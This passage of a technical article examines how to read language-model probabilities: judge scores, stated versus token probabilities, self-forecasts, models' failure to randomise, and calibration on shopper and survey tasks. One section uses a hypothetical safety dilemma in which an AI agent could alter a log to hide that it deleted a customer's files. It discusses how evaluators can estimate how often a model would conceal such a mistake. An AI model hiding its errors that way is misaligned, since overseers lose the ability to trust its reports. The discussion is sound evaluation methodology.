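| Left out | 56% |

The first two rows differ by 20 percentage points because the evaluator's program uses ≥ in one and > in the other. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues resolve ties in favour of acting, much as *General Decision Models* resolves them in favour of "true". This choice is harmless for someone who has to act, because both actions have the same expected loss at the threshold, but it biases a count of decisions towards one option whenever the model is undecided. Counting each tie as half a decision for each option avoids the bias. Reporting ties separately is more informative, since equal probabilities can also mean that the model doesn't know, refuses to answer or rejects both options.

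### Token probabilities in model-as-judge research

Researchers have measured the effects of conversion rules most directly in work on language models as judges, where they can check the results against human preferences. In the main setting of *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had a judge score two responses to the same request separately, from 1 to 9, and read the probability of each score from the judge's token probabilities. They then compared the responses by either their most likely scores or their probability-weighted mean scores.

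Suppose the judge gives one response a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and gives the other a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. The responses tie at 8 if we compare their most likely scores, but the first wins by 8.4 to 7.6 if we compare their means.

The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges, two datasets and several ways of asking. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses with known human preferences, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. In these RewardBench results, the judges scored responses without reasoning first.

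Ties explain nearly all of this gain. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. On those pairs, the mean picked the better response 72% of the time. The expected gain is therefore 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 percentage points, close to the actual gain of 4.0. Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of the pairs, and the mean was right on 69% of those, so the same calculation gives a gain of 6.7 points, compared with the actual 7.1.

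Wang and colleagues also tested a counterpart of the random draw, calculating how often one response would beat the other if the judge's scores were drawn at random many times. This gave GPT-4o an accuracy of 87.8%, almost the same as with the mean. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) used the probabilities that small open models gave to each score, and likewise found that the mean score usually matched human ratings better than the most likely score did.

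These gains don't carry over directly to a single two-option question. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the mean is just the probability of A, which is above 0.5 exactly when A is the more likely option. Using the mean and choosing the more likely option can therefore lead to different decisions only when the evaluator combines several answers.

A common reason to combine answers is to correct for the order of the options. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.90 when A comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.65, a decision for A. Converting each probability to a decision first gives one vote for A and one for B, a tie. When Llama-3.1-8B compared responses in both orders and could answer "better", "equal" or "worse", averaging the probabilities before taking the most likely answer raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. But the squared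 error rose from 0.240 to 0.265, because this method produced a clear winner even when the two orders disagreed. Using the mean itself as a graded score gave an accuracy of 73.2% and a lower error of 0.222.

Discarding the size of a preference can also improve results. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, had eight small open models compare summaries of news articles, and read the token probabilities of the letters A and B. Each article had 16 summaries, and the judges compared every pair in both orders. The researchers averaged the two orders, then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each summary a strength s and predicts that summary i beats summary j with probability

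P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j)))

They fitted it once to hard verdicts, counting a probability of 0.5 or more as a win, and once to the probabilities themselves. The table shows how well some of the resulting rankings correlated with human ratings, where 100 is perfect agreement:

| Judge | Hard verdicts | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.6 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 36.1 | 33.2 |
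| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0 | 50.4 |
| All eight together | 47.3 | 49.4 |

Hard verdicts gave the better overall ranking for six of the eight judges, sometimes by a tiny margin, while probabilities did better for the pooled group. A second dataset of chat responses showed the same pattern. Qian and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent judgements. If a judge's probabilities all fitted one set of strengths, both methods would produce the same ranking. But judges sometimes prefer summary 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, and the sizes of their preferences conflict too. Ignoring those sizes, as hard verdicts do, helps when the sizes are mostly noise. Pooling several judges averages out much of the noise, which makes the sizes useful.

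This fits with the results of Wang and colleagues. Their hard scores lost information through ties, but a choice between two letters rarely ties, and each summary was compared with 15 others. Counting wins gives a summary a sensible rank even if it wins one comparison narrowly and loses another clearly. A benchmark that presents each dilemma only once lacks the repeated comparisons that would make up for the lost detail.

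### Stated scores and lost decisions

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used scores that the judge wrote as text, which is closer to the two-line format. For each of 5,000 requests, GPT-5 scored four candidate responses from 0 to 100, and a program selected the one with the highest score. Across all responses, the scores correlated with the reference ratings at 0.47, a level many evaluators would accept.

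GPT-5 was much less impressive at selecting responses. Landesberg measured recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieved, and GPT-5 scored 21.0%. It picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Much of the overall correlation came from agreement about which requests had good responses, and this doesn't help a judge choose between responses to the same request. Within a request, the correlation was 0.27.

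Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave identical scores to 67% of the pairs of responses to the same request. If four responses have true values of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, the program picks one at random, and the true value of its pick averages 0.74.

Asking the judge to choose the better of two responses recovered much of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 easy pairs inflated the result. When the scores had tied but the reference ratings differed, the judge almost always chose one response, with an accuracy of 78.5%. GPT-5 could therefore often tell which response was better even when it had scored them equally.

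Direct comparison did not always help. When GPT-4.1-mini compared all six pairs among four responses, recovery was 12.3%, against 26.2% with separate scores. In a pilot with GPT-5 on 40 requests, recovery was 68.6% with direct comparison and 79.8% with separate scores.

Landesberg also asked for the probability that response A was better than response B, on 490 pairs, which is nearly a two-line answer. A won 76% of the comparisons when the stated probability was between 0.8 and 1, but only 46% when it was between 0.6 and 0.8. Majority rule can therefore fail, since counting the answers in the lower range as decisions for A would have been wrong slightly more often than right. The 46% is imprecise because the 490 pairs were spread over five ranges, but an evaluator with similar results would have reason to count only probabilities above 0.8 as decisions for A.

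## Do the numbers match what the model chooses?

Researchers have compared probabilities with choices in two ways. One is to ask a model how likely it is to pick each option, then count how often it picks each. The other is to give the model probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and check whether its choices match them. Models do poorly on both tests, usually because they choose one option far more often than the probabilities imply. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the probabilities were supposed to mean.

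### Forecasting a purchase

In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, GPT-4o plays a shopper who can buy Pampers nappies, Huggies nappies or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, and Pampers cost between 25 and 40 cents. The researchers ran each of the 16 Pampers prices 1,000 times at temperature 1. GPT-4o never chose "neither".

Its choices depended heavily on price. Below 30 cents it almost always picked Pampers, and above that the share mostly fell as the price rose. The researchers fitted a standard model of consumer choice to these answers. If Pampers cost d cents more than Huggies, the fitted share of Pampers is

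share = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.57 − 0.463d))

This gives 0.99 at a price of 25 cents, 0.93 at 30, 0.56 at 35 and 0.11 at 40.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o to state percentages instead, the average for Pampers stayed between 0.42 and 0.49 at every price. At 25 cents, GPT-4o chose Pampers almost every time but put the probability of doing so below 50%. A manufacturer who relied on the stated numbers would expect a price rise from 25 to 40 cents to reduce its market share by at most 7 percentage points, whereas the simulated shoppers' choices imply a drop of nearly 90.

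Token probabilities did match the choices. The researchers read them at the point in each reply where the model named a brand, and the average over 1,000 runs was almost identical to the share of runs in which the model chose that brand. The paper proves that the two must agree on average under plain sampling at temperature 1, even if the model writes different words before its choice. Suppose that half of a model's replies begin in a way that leads to A with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.3. The average token probability is 0.6, and the model also picks A in 60% of runs. A single run would give a reading of 0.9 or 0.3, so estimating the 60% requires averaging over many runs.

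How often a model chooses an option depends on the answer format. When the researchers required a one-word reply, GPT-4o's choice frequencies moved closer to 0% or 100% at many prices. A stated probability could therefore match the choice frequency in one format but not in another.

### One airport or thirty-five

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast with many more options. Llama-3.3-70B was given a description of a traveller leaving Indianapolis and a list of 300 airports. In some requests the model named one destination, and in others it wrote a probability distribution over the whole list.

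| | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Different airports in 300 single choices | 1 | 2 |
| Different airports in the stated distributions | 35 | 34 |
| Divergence between the two | 0.64 | 0.61 |

At the lower temperature, all 300 choices were Chicago O'Hare. At the higher one, 97% were O'Hare and the rest were Midway, Chicago's other airport.

The last row gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions P and Q are from their average M:

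JS(P, Q) = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

Here KL(P, M) is the sum of p × log₂(p/m) over all the options, where p and m are an option's probabilities under P and M. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. The model picked O'Hare every time, so a divergence of 0.64 means that its stated distribution gave O'Hare a probability of about 0.18.

These figures are not a fair guide to two-line answers. If a model states 0.7 and 0.3 but always picks the first option, the divergence is only 0.17. With two options, the divergence cannot exceed 0.31 if the model always picks an option it gave a probability of at least 0.5.

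Huang and colleagues interpret the single choice as the model's best guess and the stated distribution as its beliefs about all the possible outcomes, so they do not treat the gap between the two as a failure.

### Can training improve self-forecasts?

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested a wider range of predictions that models make about themselves. Its benchmark has nine kinds of question, two of which resemble the forecasts discussed here. In these two, the model estimates either how likely a given change to a prompt is to change its answer, or how often its replies would contain some feature, such as a particular kind of code. The researchers then sample replies from the same model to find the actual rate.

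In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability of 0.92 that its solution to a programming problem would call at least one of a list of built-in functions. Only one of five sampled solutions did. Even with so few samples, the chance of seeing one or none would be about 1 in 5,000 if the true rate were 0.92. Zeng and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it is not typical.

A forecast on these two kinds of question scores one minus the squared difference between the stated and actual rates. Skill is that score minus the score of a simple rule that gives the model's average rate for every question. Positive skill means the forecasts contain information about the particular question, and negative skill means always giving the average would have scored better. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147 across all nine kinds of question, on a scale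 that runs to 1.

Zeng and colleagues then trained three open models with rewards for accurate self-predictions on a mixture of tasks. The table gives their skill before and after training:

| Model | All nine kinds | Rate of changed answers | Rate of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 to 0.092 | −0.110 to −0.015 | −0.116 to −0.006 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 to 0.120 | −0.069 to −0.073 | 0.050 to 0.056 |
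| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 to 0.127 | −0.048 to −0.040 | −0.103 to −0.037 |

The overall scores rose after training, but five of the six rate forecasts were still slightly worse than always giving the average. Training a model only to predict the rate of changed answers brought its skill on that task to between −0.025 and 0.006, about as good as always giving the average.

Some of the overall gain also came from better formatting, because unreadable answers get the worst possible score. More accurate predictions accounted for 38% of the improvement in GPT-OSS-20B's raw scores, 45% of Llama's and 88% of Qwen's.

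The trained models did not consistently predict themselves better than other models did. Qwen sometimes predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted itself better than it predicted the other. A correct self-forecast may therefore come from general knowledge of how language models behave, so an evaluator cannot assume that a model has special access to its own future choices.

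### Asking for "1" 49% of the time

In the reverse test, the researcher supplies the probabilities, so the model doesn't have to forecast. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, and made 100 separate calls for each value of p. Its answers switched from almost always "0" to almost always "1" when p rose above 0.5. At p = 0.45, for example, it answered "1" in 2% of calls. Seven other models showed the same jump.

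*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) reports a larger test on newer models, with nine target probabilities between 1% and 99%. Each prompt named two letters and the probability of choosing each, and the model made each decision in a new conversation. Foster varied the letters and their order so that a fixed preference for a letter or position would cancel out. In a second version, the models could request random numbers between 0 and 1. For instance, a model told to choose J with probability 0.25 could choose J whenever the number was below 0.25.

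The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the target and the share of choices when the models reasoned first:

| Model | No random numbers | Random numbers available |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 |

Foster collected a limited number of choices, so even if the models followed the targets perfectly, the first three would show a gap of about 2.5 points and the others 1.3. With random numbers, the models were therefore about as accurate as this test could detect.

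The errors in the middle column are close to those a model would make by always choosing the likelier letter. That rule is off by 1 point at a target of 99%, 10 points at 90%, 25 at 75% and 33 at two-thirds, with the same errors at the matching targets below 50%. The average over all nine targets is 15.4 points, counting the error at 50% as zero.

When they reasoned and the probabilities were unequal, four of the six models always chose the likelier letter. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. Reasoning made Nemotron much more predictable, since it chose the less likely letter 1,450 times when it answered immediately. Qwen's average error roughly doubled with reasoning, from 9.1 to 18.4 points. Gemma always chose the likelier letter even without reasoning, so reasoning is not the only cause of that behaviour.

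Some of the models' reasoning shows how this happens. Foster also had the models play a game in which a predictable player loses money to a clever opponent, so the best strategy is to randomise. In a sample of 48 replies from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku, the models calculated the correct mix of actions every time and then argued for one action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it should in theory be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

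### Why a higher temperature barely helps

Yang and Zhang raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to 2, the maximum, and the results hardly changed. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) explain why in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with 0.3, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it always chose B, so the instruction did affect its choice.

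A temperature of T divides the natural logarithm of the odds by T. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the log odds of the leading answer over the next were 14, or about 1.2 million to 1. A temperature of 2 reduces the log odds to 7, which is still about 1,100 to 1. Odds of 70 to 30 have a logarithm of only 0.85, so reaching them would take a temperature of about 14/0.85, or 16.5.

Changing the prompt did not solve the problem either. Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking for one choice at a time, including step-by-step reasoning and a warning about the bias. They measured the error as total variation distance, which for two options is the difference between the target probability of A and the share of A. Across five tasks, some with more than two options, the average error was between 0.43 and 0.52. When they asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution instead, the error was 0.03.

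Jang and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that the model knows the distribution but cannot act on it. But the prompt on these tasks contained the target, so GPT-4o could describe it by repeating the prompt. The target is also a bad forecast of the model's behaviour. If a model picks A in all 200 calls, the accurate forecast is 1.00 and 0.00, not the target's 0.70 and 0.30.

The problem grows during the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and give good answers. For OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from every stage, the average error rose from 0.236 after the initial training on text to 0.442 at the end. Extra training alone does not explain the rise. The error of a Qwen2.5 model was 0.203 after the initial training and 0.168 after much more training on code, but 0.540 in the version trained to follow instructions. This fits Wagner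 and Abend's argument that later training shifts a model from reproducing frequencies to searching for the best single answer.

The instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B seems to contradict the pattern, since it came within 0.02 of a 70/30 target. That may be luck, because the model gave one side about 91% of the time when Jang and colleagues asked it to imitate a fair coin.

### Order, favourite words and quotas

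When the target is exactly 50%, neither option is more likely, and irrelevant details can decide the choice. Yang and Zhang gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 11 pairs of words, such as "sun" and "moon", with equal probabilities. It chose one set of words 75.5% of the time when they came first and 62.6% when they came second. It therefore favoured certain words, and also whichever word came first. When Yang and Zhang lowered the target for the favoured set to 49%, the model never chose those words, even when they came first.

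An average can hide such effects. When Foster's prompt stated a probability of 50% for one letter, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose that letter in 51% of replies overall, but in 35% when the letter came first in the list of options and in 67% when it came second.

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, had already found preferences of this kind in token probabilities. They described a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones and told models to match their probabilities to the numbers when naming the colour drawn. The correct probability of red is 99/197, or 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. GPT-4o-mini often favoured the first colour whatever the numbers were. If one colour was white, the model tended to pick the other colour when white came second, and the more numerous colour when white came first. None of the 12 models did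 as well as a rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous colour.

Models can come much closer to a target if they see their earlier choices, but they do so by filling a quota. In Foster's test, Gemma made sequences of ten decisions with a target of 50%, and all 48 sequences contained exactly five of each letter. About 12 would be expected to do so by chance. With a target of one-third, 44 sequences contained the named letter exactly three times, when chance would again produce about 12. An evaluator who measures a choice frequency within one conversation can therefore get an even split from a model that would give the same answer in every new conversation.

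### Why a firm choice can follow from a belief of 0.6

The jump at 50% is a failure if the model was told to randomise, but a sensible decision-maker trying to choose well should produce the same jump.

Wagner and Abend's biased coin was one example, since always answering "heads" gives the most correct predictions. In general, if a model believes that A is right with probability p and picks A in a share q of runs, its chance of being right is

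R = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p) = (1 − p) + q × (2p − 1)

If p is above 0.5, the last bracket is positive, so R is highest when q is 1, even if the belief is only 0.6. Matching the choices to the belief makes the model less accurate without making it more honest.

In the bookkeeper's dilemma, suppose the model thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the grant's rules require the backdated receipt to be reported. Suppose also that the bookkeeper should tell the director if they do and speak privately to the colleague if they don't, and that the two mistakes are equally bad. The model should recommend telling the director in every run. It should do the same at 0.51 or 0.95, so we can infer only that its probability is above 0.5 from a choice frequency of 100%. If one mistake is worse, the model should switch at a different probability, but its choice still shouldn't vary between runs above or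 below that point.

Foster notes that in experiments where one outcome is more common than another, people tend to guess each outcome roughly as often as it occurs. They would be right more often if they always guessed the more common one, but their habit may make it seem natural to expect a model with a belief of 0.6 in A to choose A 60% of the time.

A model's choices may also be noisy without matching its beliefs. Imagine a model that picks A with probability

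1 / (1 + e^−k(2p − 1))

where a larger k makes it more consistent. With k at 10 and a belief of 0.6, it picks A in 88% of runs. The frequency rises with the belief, but anyone who read it as the belief would be far off.

### When the gap is an error

Suppose a model writes 0.6 for A and then picks A in every run. How bad that is depends on the question:

| Meaning of the 0.6 | Is picking A every time consistent with it? |
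|---|---|
| Probability that A is correct | Yes |
| Strength of the case for A | Yes |
| Forecast of the share of runs in which the model picks A | No, the forecast is 40 points too low |
| Target rate that the model should follow | No, the model picks A 40 points too often |

GPT-4o's answers about nappies belong in the third row, because the researchers asked for the probability that it "would choose" each brand. It may have answered for shoppers in general, which would explain why its numbers resemble market shares but not why they barely changed with price. Even if it did, the evaluator can't use a forecast that answers a different question.

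A forecast of 0.6 can also be reasonable for a model that makes the same choice on every run. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 in each of 100 different dilemmas. In 60 of the dilemmas it then picks A on every run, and in the other 40 it picks B on every run. The forecasts are well calibrated across the dilemmas, because A wins in 60% of them, but none matches the rate in its own dilemma, which is either 0% or 100%. An evaluator who reads 0.6 as variation between runs mistakes the model's uncertainty about its choice for randomness in the choice.

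Yang and Zhang describe a practical task in which the model has to match a target rate. A fragment of genetic material fits two genes equally well. 1,000 earlier fragments clearly came from gene A and 1,500 from gene B, and the model has to assign the new one so that the final counts reflect how active each gene is. All five models tested calculated that they should answer A 40% of the time, but they answered B nearly every time. If 1,000 more ambiguous fragments arrived and a model assigned them all to B, gene A's share would fall from 40% to about 29%. Always choosing B makes the result wrong even when the model has the right proportions, because the task depends on the total and not on any single answer.

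Simulations of people raise the same issue. It is reasonable to recommend O'Hare every time a traveller asks, but a simulation that sent all 300 travellers there would be a poor model of air traffic. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer survey questions as people with particular backgrounds, and in 57% of the combinations of person and question, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls. A researcher who treated those 50 answers as coming from 50 different people with the same background would greatly underestimate how much such people disagree.

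A mismatch in direction is harder to justify. If a model rates the considerations 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B but always picks B, a tendency to choose firmly doesn't justify the mismatch, because the choice contradicts the rating. If the numbers instead express a belief about a fact, picking the less likely option can still be right when wrongly picking the more likely one would be worse.

### Reading 0.9 and 0.1 on a safety dilemma

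In a hypothetical scenario, an AI agent has accidentally deleted a customer's files and can either report the mistake (A) or alter the log to hide it (B). If the model's two-line answer gives 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, these numbers don't by themselves show that it hides its mistakes 10% of the time.

That conclusion holds only if the pair is a forecast of the model's own choices and the forecast is accurate. The pair is not a forecast if the prompt asked which action is right or how strong the case for each is. A model might then write 0.1 for B because it sees a small consideration in B's favour, such as sparing the customer worry, and still report the mistake in every run. If the prompt just asked for probabilities, nobody can tell whether the pair is a forecast. Even if it is, the studies of nappies and self-prediction give little reason to rely on its accuracy.

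The true rate could be much lower than 10%, but it could also be higher. GPT-4o gave a probability below 0.5 for a brand it chose almost every time, so a model can do something more often than its stated probability suggests.

Even an accurate average of 10% could describe two different models. Suppose both write 0.9 and 0.1 in each of 100 such dilemmas. One hides its mistake in a random tenth of runs of every dilemma, while the other always hides it in ten of the dilemmas and never in the other 90. If the evaluator runs each dilemma once, both models will hide about ten mistakes. In use, though, the second model will fail every time one of those ten situations comes up, so asking it again will not help. It may be easier to fix, because its developers can look for what the ten situations have in common.

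Repeated runs can separate these cases. If a model hid its mistake in 10% of runs, the chance of seeing no such case in 29 independent runs would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. So 29 clean runs are good evidence that the rate in that dilemma is below 10%. Equally good evidence that it is below 1% requires 299 clean runs. If a model answers without reasoning and its token probabilities are accessible, the evaluator can read the rate directly from them. Wasson and colleagues did this separately for each order of the options, which also shows whether the order affects the answer.

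These runs should use the format in which the model will work, since GPT-4o's choices changed when it had to answer in one word. Testing every dilemma 299 times is expensive, and the probabilities the model states might help an evaluator decide where to start. But an evaluator who skips the dilemmas with reassuring probabilities will miss any in which the model writes 0.9 for reporting a mistake and then hides it every time.

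## Are stated probabilities more accurate than other readouts?

Whether stated probabilities are more accurate depends on what they are used for. In tests against real outcomes, they have sometimes matched the true rates far better than token probabilities, but token probabilities have often been as good or better at separating likely cases from unlikely ones. When models describe how a population would answer, stating the whole distribution is usually more accurate than sampling one answer at a time.

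Ranking means giving higher numbers to cases where the event happens. Researchers often measure it with AUC, the chance that a random case where the event happened has a higher number than a random case where it did not, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration and matching a population are separate goals, and matching a population only requires the right overall shares.

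Suppose four customers receive a coupon and only Ana uses it. Three invented readouts give these probabilities of use:

| Readout | Ana | The other three | AUC | Brier score | Predicted share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 75% |
| Q | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 25% |
| R | 0.05 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.408 | 25% |

P ranks Ana first but predicts three times the actual number of users. Dividing its probabilities by three would correct the total and cut its Brier score to 0.164, the best of all. Its AUC would stay at 1, because AUC depends only on the order. Q has the right rate but doesn't help in choosing whom to target. R has the right total but gives the wrong person a probability close to 1.

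### Predicting what shoppers do

Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, compared readouts with records of what customers did. They kept each model's weights and the facts in the prompt fixed and changed only how they asked for the answer. The four tasks were to predict whether customers would redeem a coupon at a South-East Asian grocery chain, redeem a voucher at an online shop, react to the removal of a product, or redeem a coupon from a US grocery campaign.

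For the token probability, the prompt told the model to answer exactly YES or NO, and the researchers renormalised the probabilities of those two words at the first token. In another version, the model wrote two to four sentences of reasoning in the customer's voice before the researchers read the same token probability. For the stated probability, the model gave a number from 0 to 100 before any verdict.

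All three researchers work for Amity Group, a company that builds models of this kind, but the results are not very favourable to its product. Written explanations, one of the product's attractions, made the predictions worse. Conventional statistical models also did better wherever the researchers could fit them to the same data.

The open models were an untuned Qwen3.5-27B and four versions trained on customer behaviour. The table shows how many AUC points (hundredths) the token probability gained when the model did not write its reasoning first:

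| Version | Grocery coupon | Online voucher | US campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | −2.2 | +2.5 | +3.9 |
| Trained on many tasks, answer only | +1.5 | +8.4 | not tested |
| Trained on invented customer profiles | +9.5 | +14.5 | not tested |
| Trained to explain before answering | +13.7 | +12.5 | +9.3 |
| Trained on the US campaign task, answer only | not tested | not tested | +3.0 |

Kraisingkorn and colleagues found that answering directly gave a better ranking than answering after reasoning in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. Two of the 13 are not in the table. One is the product-removal task, where answers given after reasoning put all 380 customers in the same category, while token probabilities from the same weights had an AUC of 0.766. The other is GPT-5.5, whose interface hides token probabilities, so the comparison was between a number stated before reasoning (0.824)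 and one stated after (0.810).

The exception is the untuned model on the grocery coupon task. The same model did better answering directly on the other two tasks in the table, so the result does not show that untuned models generally benefit from reasoning first. The difference of 0.022 could also easily be chance, because about 400 of the 2,000 customers redeemed the coupon, which gives each AUC a standard error of roughly 0.016.

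The paper gives a probability of about 0.003 that 12 or more agreements in 13 would occur by chance. That calculation treats the combinations as independent, but several use the same customers and closely related models, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the figure suggests. The results for the US campaign are stronger, because the 95% interval for each difference excludes zero.

### Better calibration from a stated number

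The comparison that includes stated probabilities covers only the model version trained on many tasks, and only the grocery coupon task. In reality, 19.9% of the customers redeemed the coupon.

| Readout | AUC | Brier score | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.697 | 0.469 | 0.759 |
| Token probability after reasoning | 0.682 | 0.219 | 0.213 |
| Stated probability | 0.689 | 0.149 | 0.222 |

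The three readouts rank customers about equally well, but the direct token probability is far too high. It resembles readout P in the coupon example. Asking for a number cut the Brier score by more than two thirds with no extra training, making it nearly as low as the score for GPT-5.5's stated numbers (0.143).

A forecast of 0.199 for every customer would score 0.199 × 0.801, or about 0.159. The stated probabilities beat that by only 0.010, so most of their advantage over the token probabilities comes from getting the general level right. An evaluator with some past outcomes could get much of the same benefit by rescaling the token probabilities.

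When Kraisingkorn and colleagues asked for a quantity that was absent from the training data, the share of customers a shop would lose by removing a product, the trained models gave almost the same number for every product. GPT-5.5 ranked the products well but was about 17 percentage points too optimistic each time. The version trained on the US campaign already had well-calibrated token probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.104. Asking it for a number lowered its AUC by 4.6 points and did not improve its calibration.

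### Why reasoning first can hurt a prediction

The proposed cause is that reasoning reduces the evidence to a few sentences. A direct answer can draw on everything in the prompt, including weak patterns that the model learned from thousands of customers. If the model writes an explanation first, its answer tends to follow that explanation, and evidence the explanation omits has less influence or none.

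In the grocery coupon task, the strongest clue is how often the customer redeemed coupons in the past. For the version trained to explain before answering, the rank correlation between this clue and the predictions was 0.72 with direct answers and 0.31 after reasoning. Only 17% of its explanations mentioned the clue, and they often gave a plausible story about price instead. In the US task, a third of its explanations began with one of three stock openings. For the version trained on the US campaign, the predictions there remained correlated with the main clue (0.74 before reasoning and 0.72 after), and AUC fell by only 3 points.

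The customer's history is still in the prompt when the model answers, so the model could go back to it. Kraisingkorn and colleagues' claim that evidence missing from the text cannot be recovered is therefore too strong. The correlations suggest that these models mostly don't go back to the history, but these correlations come from a handful of models and cannot prove the cause.

Other tests in the paper rule out simpler explanations. Inserting an empty reasoning block barely changed the AUC on the voucher task (0.745, against 0.748 without the block), so the content of the reasoning matters, not its layout. Combining three sampled explanations recovered only 28% of the loss, so an unlucky sample was not the main problem. The most direct test changed only the order of the decision and the reasoning. The AUC was 0.736 with the decision first and 0.649 with the reasoning first.

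In a two-line format, there is reason to ask for the numbers before any explanation, because an explanation written afterwards cannot change them, although it may not describe how the model arrived at them. Yamin and colleagues' heart-disease prompt has a similar effect because it bans extra text.

The advice does not apply to questions that require step-by-step working. A model that has to compute 15/24 from a table of counts benefits from writing down the steps, and Jhang found that writing out the arithmetic removed an error caused by wording. A shopper's decision has no such steps, so a model that writes out its reasoning can only select from the evidence.

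On survey questions, the effect of reasoning before answering also depends on the model. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, had models state how people's answers to a survey would be distributed, and scored the match with the actual distribution on a scale from 0 to 100. On a health survey, reasoning before answering raised the score of a small model, OLMo-2-7B, from 59.8 to 86.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score barely changed, from 89.3 to 88.8. But when the prompt also told Claude to answer as a member of a particular group, reasoning lowered its score from 89.0 to 79.7. In one case, Claude reasoned that men report more confidence in their scientific knowledge than women, then exaggerated the difference.

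Banning extra text also may not stop a model from reasoning. GPT-5.5 does hidden reasoning before it writes its reply, so putting the number first changes only the order of the visible text. That may be one reason the order made so little difference for this model. To get an answer without reasoning, an evaluator has to turn reasoning off in the model's settings, where that is possible.

### Other outcomes, other winners

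On factual questions, stated probabilities can be less well calibrated than scores based on token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* tested five open models on four sets of questions. Each model gave an answer and the probability that it was correct. The researchers then computed a token score for the same answer, an average of its tokens' probabilities, after each of two prompts.

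| Readout | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token score after the question alone | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token score after the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence, so lower is better. AUC here measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The stated probability has a higher AUC than one token score and a lower AUC than the other, although the answers are identical. On average, it is less well calibrated than either token score. In 8 of the 20 combinations, which readout had the lower calibration error clearly depended on the prompt.

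The two token scores have similar calibration errors but err in opposite directions. The average score was 0.149 after the question alone, usually well below the models' accuracy, and 0.732 after the original prompt, above their accuracy in every combination. Any claim that stated probabilities are more or less accurate than token probabilities therefore needs to specify the prompt used to obtain the token probabilities.

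Training can also improve the calibration of token probabilities. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, had models predict whether users of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given the users' earlier reactions. Training Ministral 3 8B on this task reduced the calibration error of its token probabilities from 0.200 to 0.006 and raised its accuracy from 54% to 76%.

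This agrees with Wagner and Abend's argument that training a model on records of what people did teaches it how often they do it, so its token probabilities should come to match those rates. The study did not ask the models to state probabilities, so it cannot show which readout would have been more accurate after training.

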